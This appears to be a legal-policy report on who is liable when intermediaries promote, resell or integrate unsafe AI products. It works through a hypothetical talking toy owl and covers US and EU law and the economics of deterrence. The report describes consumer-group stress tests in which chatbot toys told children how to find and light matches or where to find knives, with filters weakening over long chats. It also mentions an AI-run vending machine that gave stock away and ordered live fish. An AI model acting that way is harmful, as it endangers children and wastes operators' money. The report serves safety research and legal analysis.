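# Liability for those who promote, resell or integrate unsafe AI products

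## Who stands between an AI developer and the person harmed

Liability is the legal duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying for it. When an AI product hurts someone, there may be several others between that person and the company that trained the model: someone paid to recommend the product, a shop or website that sold it, and another company that built the model into its own product. American law has rules for each of them, most of them much older than the technology. The European Union, the main contrast in this report, has just rewritten part of its law. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

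The company that trains a model or designs an AI system is the *developer*. Anyone between the developer and the person harmed is an *intermediary*. Intermediaries often turn a model into a system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a program that processes inputs to perform some task, and a system as one or more models joined to other parts, such as a chat interface, that make them usable in practice. A firm that never trained a model can do this joining, and it affects how safe the system is even if the firm adds little more than content filters and a screen to type into.

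### The talking owl

The later sections use one invented case. A developer licenses a language model to a toymaker. The toymaker builds it into a stuffed owl for children aged four and up, writes the instructions that steer the model's answers, and adds a filter against unsuitable talk. A shop buys several hundred owls to resell. An online marketplace also lists the owl and handles payment and delivery, but never owns the owls. The toymaker pays a woman who reviews toys on video to recommend the owl to her followers. The toymaker's shares trade on a stock exchange, and a stock promoter is paid to recommend them to his subscribers. Then a six-year-old asks the owl about birthday candles. The answer includes where families usually keep matches and how to strike one. She tries it, and the fire burns her and a visiting friend.

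The developer, the toymaker, the shop, the marketplace, the video maker and the stock promoter all had some part in the story. Later sections cover which of them is liable, to whom and why, and vary the facts where they affect the answer.

Apart from the burns, most of this example is based on real events. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tests toys every year, and in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) reported disturbing conversations with AI toys. One was Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, which gave researchers details on finding and lighting matches. OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). A year later PIRG tested seven chatbot toys. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday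 Safety Tests* (2026), a $120 stuffed panda produced a ten-point list of places to find knives, and its filter became less reliable as the conversation went on. Kumma did better and cut such talk off. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the tests show that toys can give these answers, but not how often a child at play would hear one.

Within days, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys that PIRG had flagged, as Belsky reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (2026). By 3 December Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands and was requiring sellers of AI toys to get approval first, according to Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*. California's four-year moratorium on making and selling certain chatbot toys starts on 1 January 2027, and a five-year one in New York follows on 22 February. The owl is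 sold somewhere without such a ban.

### The roles

A *promoter* urges others to buy a product or invest in its maker, usually for pay. If the audience takes the message as the promoter's own opinion or experience, the promoter is also an *endorser*. The video maker is an endorser if her viewers believe that she has tried the owl and likes it. An actor who plays a delighted parent in an obviously scripted commercial is generally not an endorser. The stock promoter recommends a share, not a product for parents.

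A *distributor* passes on a product that it did not make. Wholesalers, shops, marketplaces and app stores are all distributors, though the boundaries of the category are unclear. The new directive defines a distributor as anyone in the supply chain, other than the manufacturer or importer, who makes the product available on the market (Council of the EU, 2024). It adds a separate category, "fulfilment service provider", for businesses that offer at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching without owning the goods. American courts have struggled to classify the same businesses. A federal appeals court asked the Texas Supreme Court whether Amazon is a "seller" of goods that other merchants own when Amazon controls the transaction and the delivery. The Texas court answered that, under Texas law, it is not.

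An *integrator* builds someone else's AI model or system into its own product or service, as the toymaker does. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) treat integrators as one of two new classes of intermediary that general-purpose models have created. The other is the model adapter, which trains an existing model further for a narrower task. A toymaker that trained its licensed model on a few thousand bedtime stories would be both an integrator and an adapter.

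The developer is a *component supplier* to the toymaker, because its model goes into another firm's product. The EU directive states that software is a product and that a component may be intangible. In the United States, the starting point is the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of case law that courts may adopt or reject. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners, wrote it. Section 5 sets a separate rule for component sellers, partly because, as The Florida Bar explains, the maker of the end product may know more about it. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted Section 5 as Tennessee law in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001).

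A component supplier may know very little about the finished product, and in AI this is sometimes by choice. PIRG's testers tried to sign up for access to five developers' models. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little beyond an email address and a credit card number, and that only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then made a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each time.

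*Deployer* is the hardest of these words to define. Here it means the person or firm that uses or operates an AI system. This is close to the definition in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, except that the Act leaves out personal, non-professional use, so the girl's parents are not deployers under the Act. The toymaker is a deployer in the ordinary sense if its servers carry every conversation the owl has. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) instead reserves "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model for a particular use, which is nearer to an integrator. Its term "recipient" is also useful. It means someone who experiences what the AI does without any part in producing it, and the visiting friend comes close to fitting that description.

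### One firm, several roles

A firm's role depends on what it does, so a firm can hold several roles, or take one on without meaning to. OpenAI operates ChatGPT as its own product, and was a component supplier when its model was used in the toy Kumma. Amazon sells its own stock, lists other merchants' goods and ships many of them. The EU directive treats anyone who presents themselves as a product's maker as its manufacturer, so a shop that puts its own name on someone else's toy becomes one. If a toymaker paid someone in shares to make videos about its toy, and she told her followers to buy shares too, she would be promoting both a toy and an investment.

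Liability is harder to assign because an AI toy can change after it is sold. Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, points out that the bear a grandparent buys in November may be a substantially different product by February. Kumma's safeguards, for example, have improved, and it has become less clear which model produces its conversations. Pendley is a trial lawyer who works on children's safety online, so she has a professional interest in broad duties, but she divides them in a fairly measured way. She would have the toymaker arrange and pay for new tests after each significant change, the AI supplier cooperate, and marketplaces use their purchase records to warn families who already own the toy.

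When many firms work on an AI product, knowledge about it is divided among them. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their models' failure modes but not how others will use them, while the firms that adapt the models are often smaller and less technically capable. They conclude that placing the whole regulatory burden on one party makes that party answer for things it does not know about or control. Wang and colleagues are less concerned about the number of parties, since the law copes as long as someone is liable in the end. They worry more that adapting a model changes the model itself, so a court cannot easily separate the parties' contributions to the finished product and assign fault.

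### Kinds of liability

How much this matters depends on what a claimant has to prove. *Negligence* is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. *Strict liability* is liability for harm from a defective product, whether or not the defendant was careless. If a shop sells a kettle with faulty wiring in a sealed box, a negligence claim against the shop will probably fail, because it could not have seen the fault. Under section 1 of the Restatement, though, anyone in the business of selling products who sells a defective one is subject to liability for the harm it does. A torts text on Open Casebook notes that product liability matters most in cases like this, where the store breached no ordinary duty and the manufacturer may have closed or be beyond the court's reach. Reed and colleagues' complaint about burdens outside a party's control is much weaker here, since strict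 liability imposes such burdens on purpose.

Strict liability still requires a defect. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* sorts defects into manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings. For the last two, the test is whether a reasonable alternative design or a reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is similar to the test for negligence. Strict liability and negligence can therefore be nearly the same for a manufacturer, but they remain different for a shop, because the shop did not design the product.

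*Primary liability* is liability for one's own wrong, and *secondary liability* is liability for helping or enabling someone else's. A claim that the video maker lied about trying the owl is primary, while a claim that she knowingly helped the toymaker lie is secondary and requires a wrong by the toymaker. Secondary claims also tend to depend on what the helper knew, which is hard for an outsider to prove.

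Who sues can also decide the case. In a *private lawsuit*, the person harmed asks a court for compensation and has to show a loss. In an *agency action*, a public body enforces the law on the public's behalf. It can act before anyone has lost money, and can seek orders and penalties as well as refunds. The main agencies here are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the markets for shares and other investments. Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, so a deceived buyer has to rely on other laws, mostly state laws. Under the main US rule against securities fraud, investors cannot sue a person who merely aided the fraud, but the SEC can. Either kind of plaintiff may face a defence such as Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of content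 that others provide. Both kinds of action are also supposed to make people more careful beforehand, a theory discussed in the next section.

When several defendants are liable for the same injury, *joint and several liability* makes each of them owe the injured person the whole amount, though she can collect it only once. Suppose two firms cause a $1 million injury, the court assigns 30% of the blame to the first and 70% to the second, and the second is bankrupt with no assets. Under joint and several liability, the first firm pays the full $1 million and is left with a $700,000 claim it can't collect. Without the rule, the injured person gets $300,000. Many US states have restricted the rule for some or all kinds of case. The EU directive keeps it. If a product containing a defective component causes damage, the injured person should be able to claim from both the component's maker and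 the manufacturer that built it in.

Firms can shift the loss among themselves by contract, but no such agreement can reduce what the injured person may claim. For example, the directive allows a small software company to agree that the manufacturer using its software will not seek reimbursement from it.

### Three bodies of law, three sets of people

Three bodies of law apply to the owl's story. Securities law protects investors, advertising law protects buyers, and product law protects anyone injured.

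Suppose the toymaker's publicity falsely says that the owl's filter has never failed a test. The stock promoter repeats the line to his subscribers, and one of them buys shares at a price that the truth would have lowered. The video maker repeats it to parents, and one of them buys an owl. The subscriber's complaint belongs to securities law and the parent's to advertising law, and neither depends on anyone getting burned. The visiting friend never heard the line, bought nothing and owns no shares. Her claim falls under product law and rests on her injury and the defect that caused it. *Parties to a Products Liability Action*, by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, explains that people other than the purchaser, including bystanders, can sue in US strict liability cases.

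The EU directive likewise gives the right to compensation to any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product, but it limits what counts as damage. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health, which could matter for toys that talk to small children about sex. It also covers the loss of personal data files and damage to other property, unless the owner uses that property only for work. It does not cover the price of the defective product itself. If a family's owl gave the same advice about matches but the child ignored it, the family would have to complain as buyers rather than claim under the directive.

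## How liability is meant to change what intermediaries do

Liability has two purposes, compensation and deterrence. It deters because a firm that expects to pay for an injury has a reason to prevent it. Economists have a simple model of deterrence, and most disagreements about holding intermediaries liable are ultimately about which of its assumptions are true of intermediaries.

### The basic calculation

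A firm that cares only about money takes a precaution if it costs less than the liability it removes. *Expected liability* is the chance that a court makes the firm pay, multiplied by the amount it would pay. Nobody can pay more than they have, so that amount is the smaller of the award and the firm's assets:

expected liability = chance of having to pay × the smaller of (award, assets)

Suppose the toymaker has $20 million and plans to sell 50,000 owls. With the current design, there is a 4% chance that one of them burns a child and a court awards $5 million, so expected liability is $200,000, or $4 an owl. For $90,000, a testing firm will try thousands of children's questions on the owl and repair the filter, cutting the chance to 1% and expected liability to $50,000. The toymaker buys the test because it reduces expected liability by $150,000. A second round, also $90,000, would cut the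 chance to 0.5% and save only $25,000, so the toymaker stops after one. This is the intended result, because the standard model, surveyed in Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), aims to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm, and past some point extra care costs more than the injuries it prevents.

The result depends on injured people suing. If half of them never do, the toymaker's chance of paying is 2% without the test and half a percent with it. The test then saves the toymaker only $75,000, so it won't spend $90,000 on it. In a starker example from Shavell, a harm of 100 is certain unless someone spends 1 on a precaution that cuts its probability to 1%. Suing costs the victim 200, so no victim sues and no one spends the 1. The victim has no reason to count the benefit that a credible threat of suing would bring to everyone else. Many harms from a talking toy, such as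 a bad night's sleep or a wasted $100, would probably also cost more to sue over than the victim could recover, which is one reason to have agencies that can sue without a loss of their own.

Both strict liability and negligence lead the toymaker to buy the first test, if the court sets the standard of reasonable care correctly. Under strict liability the toymaker pays for every burn, so it wants fewer of them. Under negligence, buying the test frees it from liability. The rules differ in who bears the remaining 1% risk. Strict liability adds that $50,000 to the toymaker's costs and raises the price of an owl by about $1. Under negligence the families bear it, so the owl is $1 too cheap and the toymaker sells somewhat too many. As Shavell explains, negligence controls how carefully people do something but not how much of it they do. A court will examine how the toymaker tested its filter,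 but it is much less likely to examine whether anyone should be selling chatbots to four-year-olds.

### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is *judgment-proof* if it lacks the money or insurance to pay what a court would award. Suppose a reseller that imports owls has only $40,000 and faces the same 4% chance of the same $5 million award. For $3,000, it could hire a tester and have the factory fix whatever the tester found, which would cut the chance to 1%.

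| | Toymaker | Reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $20 million | $40,000 |
| Expected liability without the precaution | $200,000 | $1,600 |
| Expected liability with it | $50,000 | $400 |
| Saving to the firm | $150,000 | $1,200 |
| Cost of the precaution | $90,000 | $3,000 |
| Does it take the precaution? | Yes | No |

The reseller won't spend $3,000 to prevent $150,000 of expected harm, because it would bear only $1,200 of that harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes the general case, in which an injurer who owns $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Such an injurer takes too little care, and may also do things that it shouldn't do at all. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the most it can lose is its $100 million. Likewise, importing the owls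 may be profitable only because someone else bears the cost of the burns.

Limited assets weaken strict liability more than negligence. If the reseller has $90,000 instead of $40,000, the precaution lowers its expected liability under strict liability from $3,600 to $900. That saves $2,700, so the reseller still won't spend $3,000 on it. Under negligence, the precaution removes the whole $3,600, so the reseller takes it. In this example, a reseller takes the precaution only if it has at least $100,000 under strict liability or $75,000 under negligence.

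Insurance could fill the gap, but the poorest firms have the least reason to buy it. If Shavell's injurer buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses it would never have borne. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that such rules can improve matters but may also shut out firms with few assets that should be in business. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful when the insurer can see how careful they are, and less careful when it can't. An insurer can check whether a warehouse has sprinklers more easily than it can check how well a toy's filter works after forty minutes of conversation.

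### Gatekeepers

When the firm that made a dangerous product can't pay, or can close and reopen under another name, lawmakers look for someone connected to the product who is easier to hold liable. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are neither the main authors nor the main beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. Kraakman had in mind accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire workers illegally. A *gatekeeper* in this sense can stop a wrong by withholding help that the wrongdoer needs.

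*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) sets out Kraakman's four conditions for gatekeeper liability. First, the misconduct must be serious and impossible to deter with practicable penalties on the wrongdoer. Second, gatekeepers must have too little private incentive, or none, to stop it. Third, they must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, regardless of the wrongdoer's preferences or alternatives. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce them to detect it at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also took into account the burden that gatekeeping places on innocent third parties.

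Whether penalties on the wrongdoer are enough depends on whether the maker can be made to pay. A toymaker with $20 million can pay for harm caused by its own owl, so on this test there is little need to pursue anyone else. The case for holding a gatekeeper liable is much stronger if the maker is a workshop abroad with $40,000 and a new brand name every season. Gatekeepers' private incentives are more mixed. The big retailers pulled the toys that PIRG had flagged without a court order, so they had some incentive to act, but they did so only after the publicity, when the toys were already on sale. Gatekeepers also often earn their income from the people they are supposed to police, as Tuch (2017) points out in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* about the law firms, banks and accountants that serve companies.

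The paid video maker is in that position, and she makes a poor gatekeeper for the owl's safety. If she refuses the job, the toymaker hires another reviewer the same day. She has no equipment or training for testing a language model, so a court that held her liable for the filter would be requiring something she can't do. But she already knows whether she has ever used the owl, and she can ask what evidence supports the claim that the filter never failed a test. Kraakman's conditions therefore support holding her responsible for what she says about the owl and her own experience with it, but give hardly any support for holding her responsible for the burns.

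An app store is much better placed to prevent harm. Suppose the owl works only with a phone app. Most phones get their apps from one of two stores, so a refusal by either would seriously hurt the toymaker's sales. But harmful answers are hard to detect. A reviewer who spends ten minutes with the app won't find an answer that comes up only after half an hour, and the toymaker can change the model on its own servers the day after approval. Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who turn people away on simple grounds, from "chaperones", who know a client well enough to monitor it closely. An app store could be a decent bouncer, for example by refusing chatbot apps for small children unless the maker supplied test results. Supervising every conversation would be a chaperone's work, and honest small developers would bear the resulting fees and delays.

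The integrator, here the toymaker, can prevent this harm more reliably than anyone else, since it wrote the instructions, chose the filter and can test the finished owl. But it isn't really a gatekeeper, because the product is its own. It can't police the developer either, since the developer would barely notice losing one toy company as a customer. The developer can act as a gatekeeper by cutting off the toymaker, as OpenAI cut off the maker of the Kumma bear.

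That episode also illustrates the standard objection to gatekeeper liability, that a customer turned away by one intermediary goes to a laxer one. A year after the suspension, Kumma was available for PIRG to test. A careful developer is also easy to avoid, since only one of the developers PIRG's testers approached asked what they meant to build. Zittrain describes a similar result in file sharing. Grokster lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the use of such software, because newer programs had no central service for a court to shut down.

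When refused products can find other outlets, liability can also give intermediaries too much reason to refuse them. Suppose an app store refuses a hundred unsafe toy apps and eighty of them find an equally good outlet. The store avoids all its expected liability for the hundred, but the public is protected from only twenty. The store then has more reason to refuse apps than the public benefit justifies, and perhaps too little reason to do the slower work of getting them fixed. Tuch lists among the system's known flaws that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent the wrong.

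Still, when a seller moves elsewhere, not all of the harm follows. An owl that sells 50,000 units on a big marketplace might sell 2,000 on an obscure site, and its answers about matches can't hurt a child who never gets one. The objection is weak where there are few outlets or where all face the same rule. It is strongest where the laxer outlet is also judgment-proof, because the remaining victims then lose their chance of compensation as well.

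What triggers liability matters as much as how large the liability is. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher of what its users wrote because Prodigy screened its message boards. Zittrain notes that the court accepted Prodigy might respond by screening less. Similarly, a rule that makes a marketplace liable for a toy only if it has tested the toy gives the marketplace a reason not to test.

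### Two firms, one filter

So far only one firm at a time could act. Suppose now that the developer and the toymaker could each block the answer about matches for $90,000, and that one fix is enough. Liability is strict and courts split every award equally. Whichever firm pays for the fix lowers its own expected liability by only $75,000, and the other firm's by the same amount. So neither pays for it, although the fix would save the two firms $150,000 in total.

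Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, analyze a general version of this problem. (A tortfeasor is someone who commits a civil wrong.) In their model, two firms dump waste in one landfill, and each pays for damage from a leak in proportion to what it dumped. The damage rises faster than the amount of waste, so a firm that dumps more raises the other's bill as well as its own. It ignores the increase in the other's bill and dumps too much. As long as both firms can pay, it makes no difference whether each owes the victim the whole sum or only its share.

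A negligence rule can do better here. If the court decides that a reasonable toymaker would have repaired the filter, and a careful developer owes nothing, a toymaker that skips the repair faces the whole $200,000 instead of half. Kornhauser and Revesz show that when the standards are set correctly and liability is joint and several, each firm does best by meeting its standard. If a careless firm owes only its own share, the victim bears part of the loss and the firm again takes too little care.

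Shavell reaches a related conclusion about comparative negligence, the rule that divides a loss between a careless injurer and a careless victim. If courts set the standard of care correctly for both parties, how they split the loss doesn't affect behaviour, because neither party will choose to be careless. The split matters when courts get the standards wrong or the parties can't predict them, and no one can yet predict with much confidence what filter a court would consider reasonable for a chatbot in a toy.

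For two firms that share liability for a loss to both have the right incentive, each must face the full extra harm that its own conduct causes, and those amounts can add up to more than the victim lost. Kornhauser and Revesz cite a rule by Miceli and Segerson that gives firms the right incentives but collects more than the damage. Shavell finds the same tension between injurers and victims. No rule based only on how careful they were can get both their care and their level of activity right, though a payment by the injurer to the state can, if victims bear their own losses. Splitting one award into percentages can't make the firms pay more than that award in total. Agency penalties are better suited to giving each firm the right incentive, at least on paper, because they needn't match what any victim lost.

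The effect of splitting liability also depends on how the firms' precautions interact. Guttel and Leshem, in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability*, find that dividing strict liability by relative responsibility leads to too little care when the precautions are substitutes, as the two fixes are here. When they are complements, meaning each makes the other more effective, the firms compete for the smaller share of the blame and spend too much on precautions.

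The rules on causation can also weaken the incentive to take care. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* describes cases in which two careless acts were each enough to cause the full harm. If the toymaker's prewritten answers and the developer's model would both have told the girl how to strike a match, each firm can truthfully say that she would have been burned anyway. Where the evidence leaves real doubt about who was at fault, courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the harm is more than 50%. A developer that expects this probability always to be 40% therefore expects to pay nothing, and liability gives it no reason to change anything. Some courts have instead made defendants pay in proportion to the probability, so this developer would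 pay $2 million of a $5 million award.

Tuch (2010) argues in *Multiple Gatekeepers* that theorists usually assume a single gatekeeper, or several who could each stop a fraud alone, but that gatekeepers in business deals often depend on one another. A marketplace and a developer, for example, may each assume that the other is responsible for vetting the toymaker. Tuch proposes reforming securities law to make gatekeepers cooperate.

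Insolvency can spread from one firm to the next. Suppose the toymaker is bankrupt and an importer with $1.5 million bears 30% of the blame. A quick recall would cut the total harm from $5 million to $3 million. If the importer owes only its share, the recall lowers its bill from $1.5 million to $900,000. Under joint and several liability, it owes $5 million without the recall and $3 million with it. Either amount would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to hurry. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect. If the importer had $10 million, joint and several liability would give it the stronger incentive, because the recall would save it $2 million instead of $600,000. They conclude that neither rule is always better when firms may be unable to pay.

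### When it doesn't matter whom the victim sues

Unlike the two dumpers at the landfill, the developer and the toymaker have a contract, so in principle they could agree to pay $45,000 each for one filter. The same reasoning suggests that it may not matter which firm the law makes liable. Suppose only the shop is liable, and it can pay. Its expected liability is $4 on an untested owl and $1 on a tested one, so it will pay the toymaker up to $3 more for a tested owl. On 50,000 owls that is $150,000, so the toymaker buys the $90,000 test, just as it would if the victim sued it directly. An *indemnity*, a contractual promise to cover another party's legal losses, has the same effect after an accident. The main difference is the expense of a second claim, by the shop against the toymaker. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system already spends a dollar or more on administration for every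 dollar that reaches a victim.

This works only if the shop can tell the two owls apart. If it can't, it pays one price for both, and testing earns the toymaker nothing. Shavell shows the same for consumers. If buyers know each product's exact risk, they will pay more for the safer one, so the maker is careful even without liability. If they know only the average risk, no maker can charge more for being careful, so none takes care. If they underestimate the average, they also buy too much, unless strict liability puts the risk into the price. Buyers' willingness to pay for safety doesn't protect the visiting friend, who didn't buy anything.

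Intermediaries have worse information when a product uses AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, widen the gaps in knowledge between model providers, system builders and deployers. One of its examples is a vending machine that Anthropic had its model Claude run. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. A toymaker that reads a developer's test results has a similar problem, since the developer didn't test the model with six-year-olds talking to a toy owl.

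Liability doesn't pass safety incentives along the supply chain if either the buyer or the supplier can't pay. An indemnity from a toymaker that has closed is worthless, and a judgment-proof shop won't pay extra for a tested owl because it never expects to pay for a burn. A liability cap has much the same effect on a rich firm. Suppose the toymaker paid the developer $60,000 last year and their contract caps the developer's liability at that amount. If the toymaker pays the family $5 million, it recovers at most $60,000. Under this contract, cutting the chance of an award from 4% to 1% is worth only $1,800 to the developer. Even with billions in assets, the developer has roughly as little reason to prevent the toymaker's losses as the judgment-proof shop has to prevent its own. Only a direct claim by the family changes that, because the cap doesn't bind them.

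### What the contracts and insurance policies cover

Caps like this are common in the AI business. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic limited the vendor's liability, with some exceptions, to what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Both companies promised to defend paying customers against claims that the service infringed copyright or other intellectual property, and Microsoft and Google made similar promises. Those promises don't help a toymaker facing a claim from a burned child's family. Customers also had to indemnify the vendor against certain claims arising from their own use of the service. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a small toymaker generally accepts the standard ones.

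Contract terms that cap the developer's liability may be reasonable. The developer can't see what most of its customers build, and a toymaker that could pass every loss back to the developer would have little reason to test its toys. Charging higher fees for riskier uses, such as toys rather than spreadsheets, would work better than a flat cap, but the developer would have to ask what each customer is making.

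Some insurers have begun to withdraw cover for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and another applies to separate product liability cover. W. R. Berkley drew up a still wider exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. Other underwriters, some at Lloyd's of London, have instead started to sell cover for AI failures.

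An insurance exclusion affects rich and poor firms differently. The toymaker with $20 million would have to pay for the burns itself, which may make it more careful if its insurer had never looked closely at the filter. A toymaker with $500,000 and no cover would save only $15,000 by buying the $90,000 test, so it skips the test, and the family can collect at most a tenth of its award. Retailers often require their suppliers to carry liability insurance, which is a private version of Shavell's compulsory cover. A shop that relies on a supplier's insurance certificate now has to read the exclusions too.

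## When promoting an AI investment makes someone liable

The stock promoter in the owl's story never handles the owl, so the harm he can do is financial. A subscriber who trusts him may pay more for the toymaker's shares than they are worth. Two American statutes deal with this. The Securities Act of 1933 mainly covers the sale of new securities to the public, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 mainly covers later trading in them. Shares are the most familiar kind of security, but a stake in a property fund is also a security, and a crypto token sometimes is. The company that creates a security is its *issuer*. An *underwriter* is a bank that brings a new issue to investors.

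The statutes and the rules under them give several grounds for liability, which differ most in what the defendant must have known and who can sue.

| Ground | What the defendant did | What the defendant must have known | Who brings the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 17(b), 1933 Act | Publicised a security for pay without disclosing the pay | Nothing in particular | SEC or prosecutors |
| Section 12(a)(1), 1933 Act | Sold, or solicited the purchase of, a security that should have been registered with the SEC and wasn't | Nothing | The buyer |
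| Section 12(a)(2), 1933 Act | Did the same in a public offering, by means of a false prospectus or a related oral statement | The defendant escapes by proving that reasonable care would not have exposed the falsehood | The buyer |
| Rule 10b-5, 1934 Act | Made or spread a false statement about a security | That it was false, or the defendant was severely reckless about it | SEC, prosecutors or investors |
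| Section 11, 1933 Act | Signed, certified or underwrote a false registration statement, or was a director | Nothing, for the issuer; others escape by proving a proper investigation | Buyers of the new shares |

### Undisclosed payment

Section 17(b) forbids anyone to publicise a security in return for payment from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer without disclosing both the payment and the amount. If the toymaker pays the promoter $20,000 and he tells subscribers that he loves the company without mentioning the payment, he has broken the law, even if his praise is true and the owl is safe. If he discloses that the toymaker paid him $20,000, he has not violated section 17(b), however extravagant his praise.

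In the best-known case, which involved crypto, Kim Kardashian promoted a token called EMAX on Instagram in 2021 and tagged the post as an ad. The SEC considered the tag inadequate because it didn't disclose that she had been paid $250,000. In 2022 she agreed to pay $1.26 million to settle. A similar tag would come much closer to being enough in a post about a toy, because the rules on consumer endorsements don't generally require disclosing the amount paid.

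The section applies only when the money comes, directly or indirectly, from an issuer, underwriter or dealer, so it may not cover a large shareholder who pays for praise in order to sell at a better price. Most courts also don't let investors sue under it, so enforcement usually depends on the SEC or a prosecutor bringing a case.

### Who counts as a seller

Section 12 lets a buyer return a security to whoever sold it and get the price back with interest. A promoter who counts as a seller may therefore owe far more than they earned. If that promoter earned $50 when a subscriber invested $10,000 on their advice, they may owe the whole $10,000.

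The leading case is *Pinter v. Dahl*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. Dahl, a real estate broker, invested in unregistered oil and gas interests and told friends and relatives about them, who also invested. He took no commission. When the venture failed, the investors sued Pinter, who had sold them the interests, and Pinter argued that Dahl should share the liability. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Social Media Communications Can Satisfy Statutory Seller Requirement* summarises the Court's test. A *statutory seller* either passes title to the buyer or solicits the purchase at least partly to serve his own financial interests or those of the security's owner. Someone who urges a friend to buy purely for the friend's benefit is not a seller. A hired promoter will usually meet the financial part of the test, since even a flat fee gives him a motive.

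The harder question has been whether a pitch to the general public counts as solicitation. The promoters of BitConnect, a crypto investment program, posted videos urging the public to buy its coins. The plaintiffs allege that it was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and that it cost investors more than $2 billion, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Eleventh Circuit Overturns Dismissal Of Cryptocurrency Ponzi Scheme Class Action Suit*. The promoters argued that only a pitch to a particular person could be solicitation, and in 2019 the trial judge agreed. In February 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reversed in *Wildes v. BitConnect*. Simpson Thacher's *Solicitation of Unregistered Securities Under Section 12 Can Occur Through Online Videos* (2022) reports that the judges found no such limit in the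 statute and noted that people had long solicited by mass communication.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reached the same result that December in a suit over Grant Cardone's property funds. Morgan Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Holds That Social Media Posts Can Give Rise to Securities* (2022) explains that the court relied on the wording of section 12, which applies to "any person" who offers or sells a security by the means it prohibits.

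A trial judge in Florida then applied *Wildes* to the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. Investors in Astrals, a project that sold digital collectibles, alleged that he had told viewers in a video to "hop on the wave" before it was too late, invited them to a chat channel and reassured them there daily. In August 2024 the judge held that the investors had adequately alleged that he was a seller, according to *But I'm a Celebrity!* (Jenkins, 2024). The claim that he controlled the project failed because the investors hadn't explained how he directed its management. O'Neal later agreed to an $11 million settlement. The ruling is weaker authority against hired promoters because O'Neal was allegedly a founder of Astrals and his son was its head of investor relations.

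New York's federal courts are stricter. They require a plaintiff to show the defendant's "direct and active participation in the solicitation of the immediate sale", as one decision put it. On 30 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer applied that standard and the test for passing title to the crypto exchange Coinbase in *Underwood v. Coinbase Global, Inc*.

Whether Coinbase passed title depended on whose tokens changed hands. In about 99.97% of the trading at issue, its software matched one customer's order with another's. Coinbase held the tokens, quoted the prices and charged fees, but under its user agreement the customers kept ownership, so it passed no title. It filled the remaining 0.03%, worth at least $178 million, from its own stock, and was a seller in those trades. Coinbase pleaded an exemption for ordinary trading, but the exemption doesn't protect issuers, underwriters or dealers,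 and the judge held that Coinbase was a dealer. He has not yet decided whether the tokens are securities.

Engelmayer held that Coinbase hadn't solicited the two lead plaintiffs' purchases, because the token prices and short descriptions it published hadn't caused either man to buy. One testified that he bought tokens on the recommendation of an influencer called BitBoy. The other testified that he watched YouTube videos by many people and didn't know whether Coinbase had made any of them. Both had looked at prices on Coinbase. Engelmayer also held that publishing prices and descriptions isn't solicitation, because otherwise the New York Stock Exchange and the *Wall Street Journal* would be sellers too. He left open whether a sweepstakes could be solicitation. Coinbase had run one that offered people who traded $100 of Dogecoin a chance at $300,000, but neither plaintiff had bought anything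 because of it.

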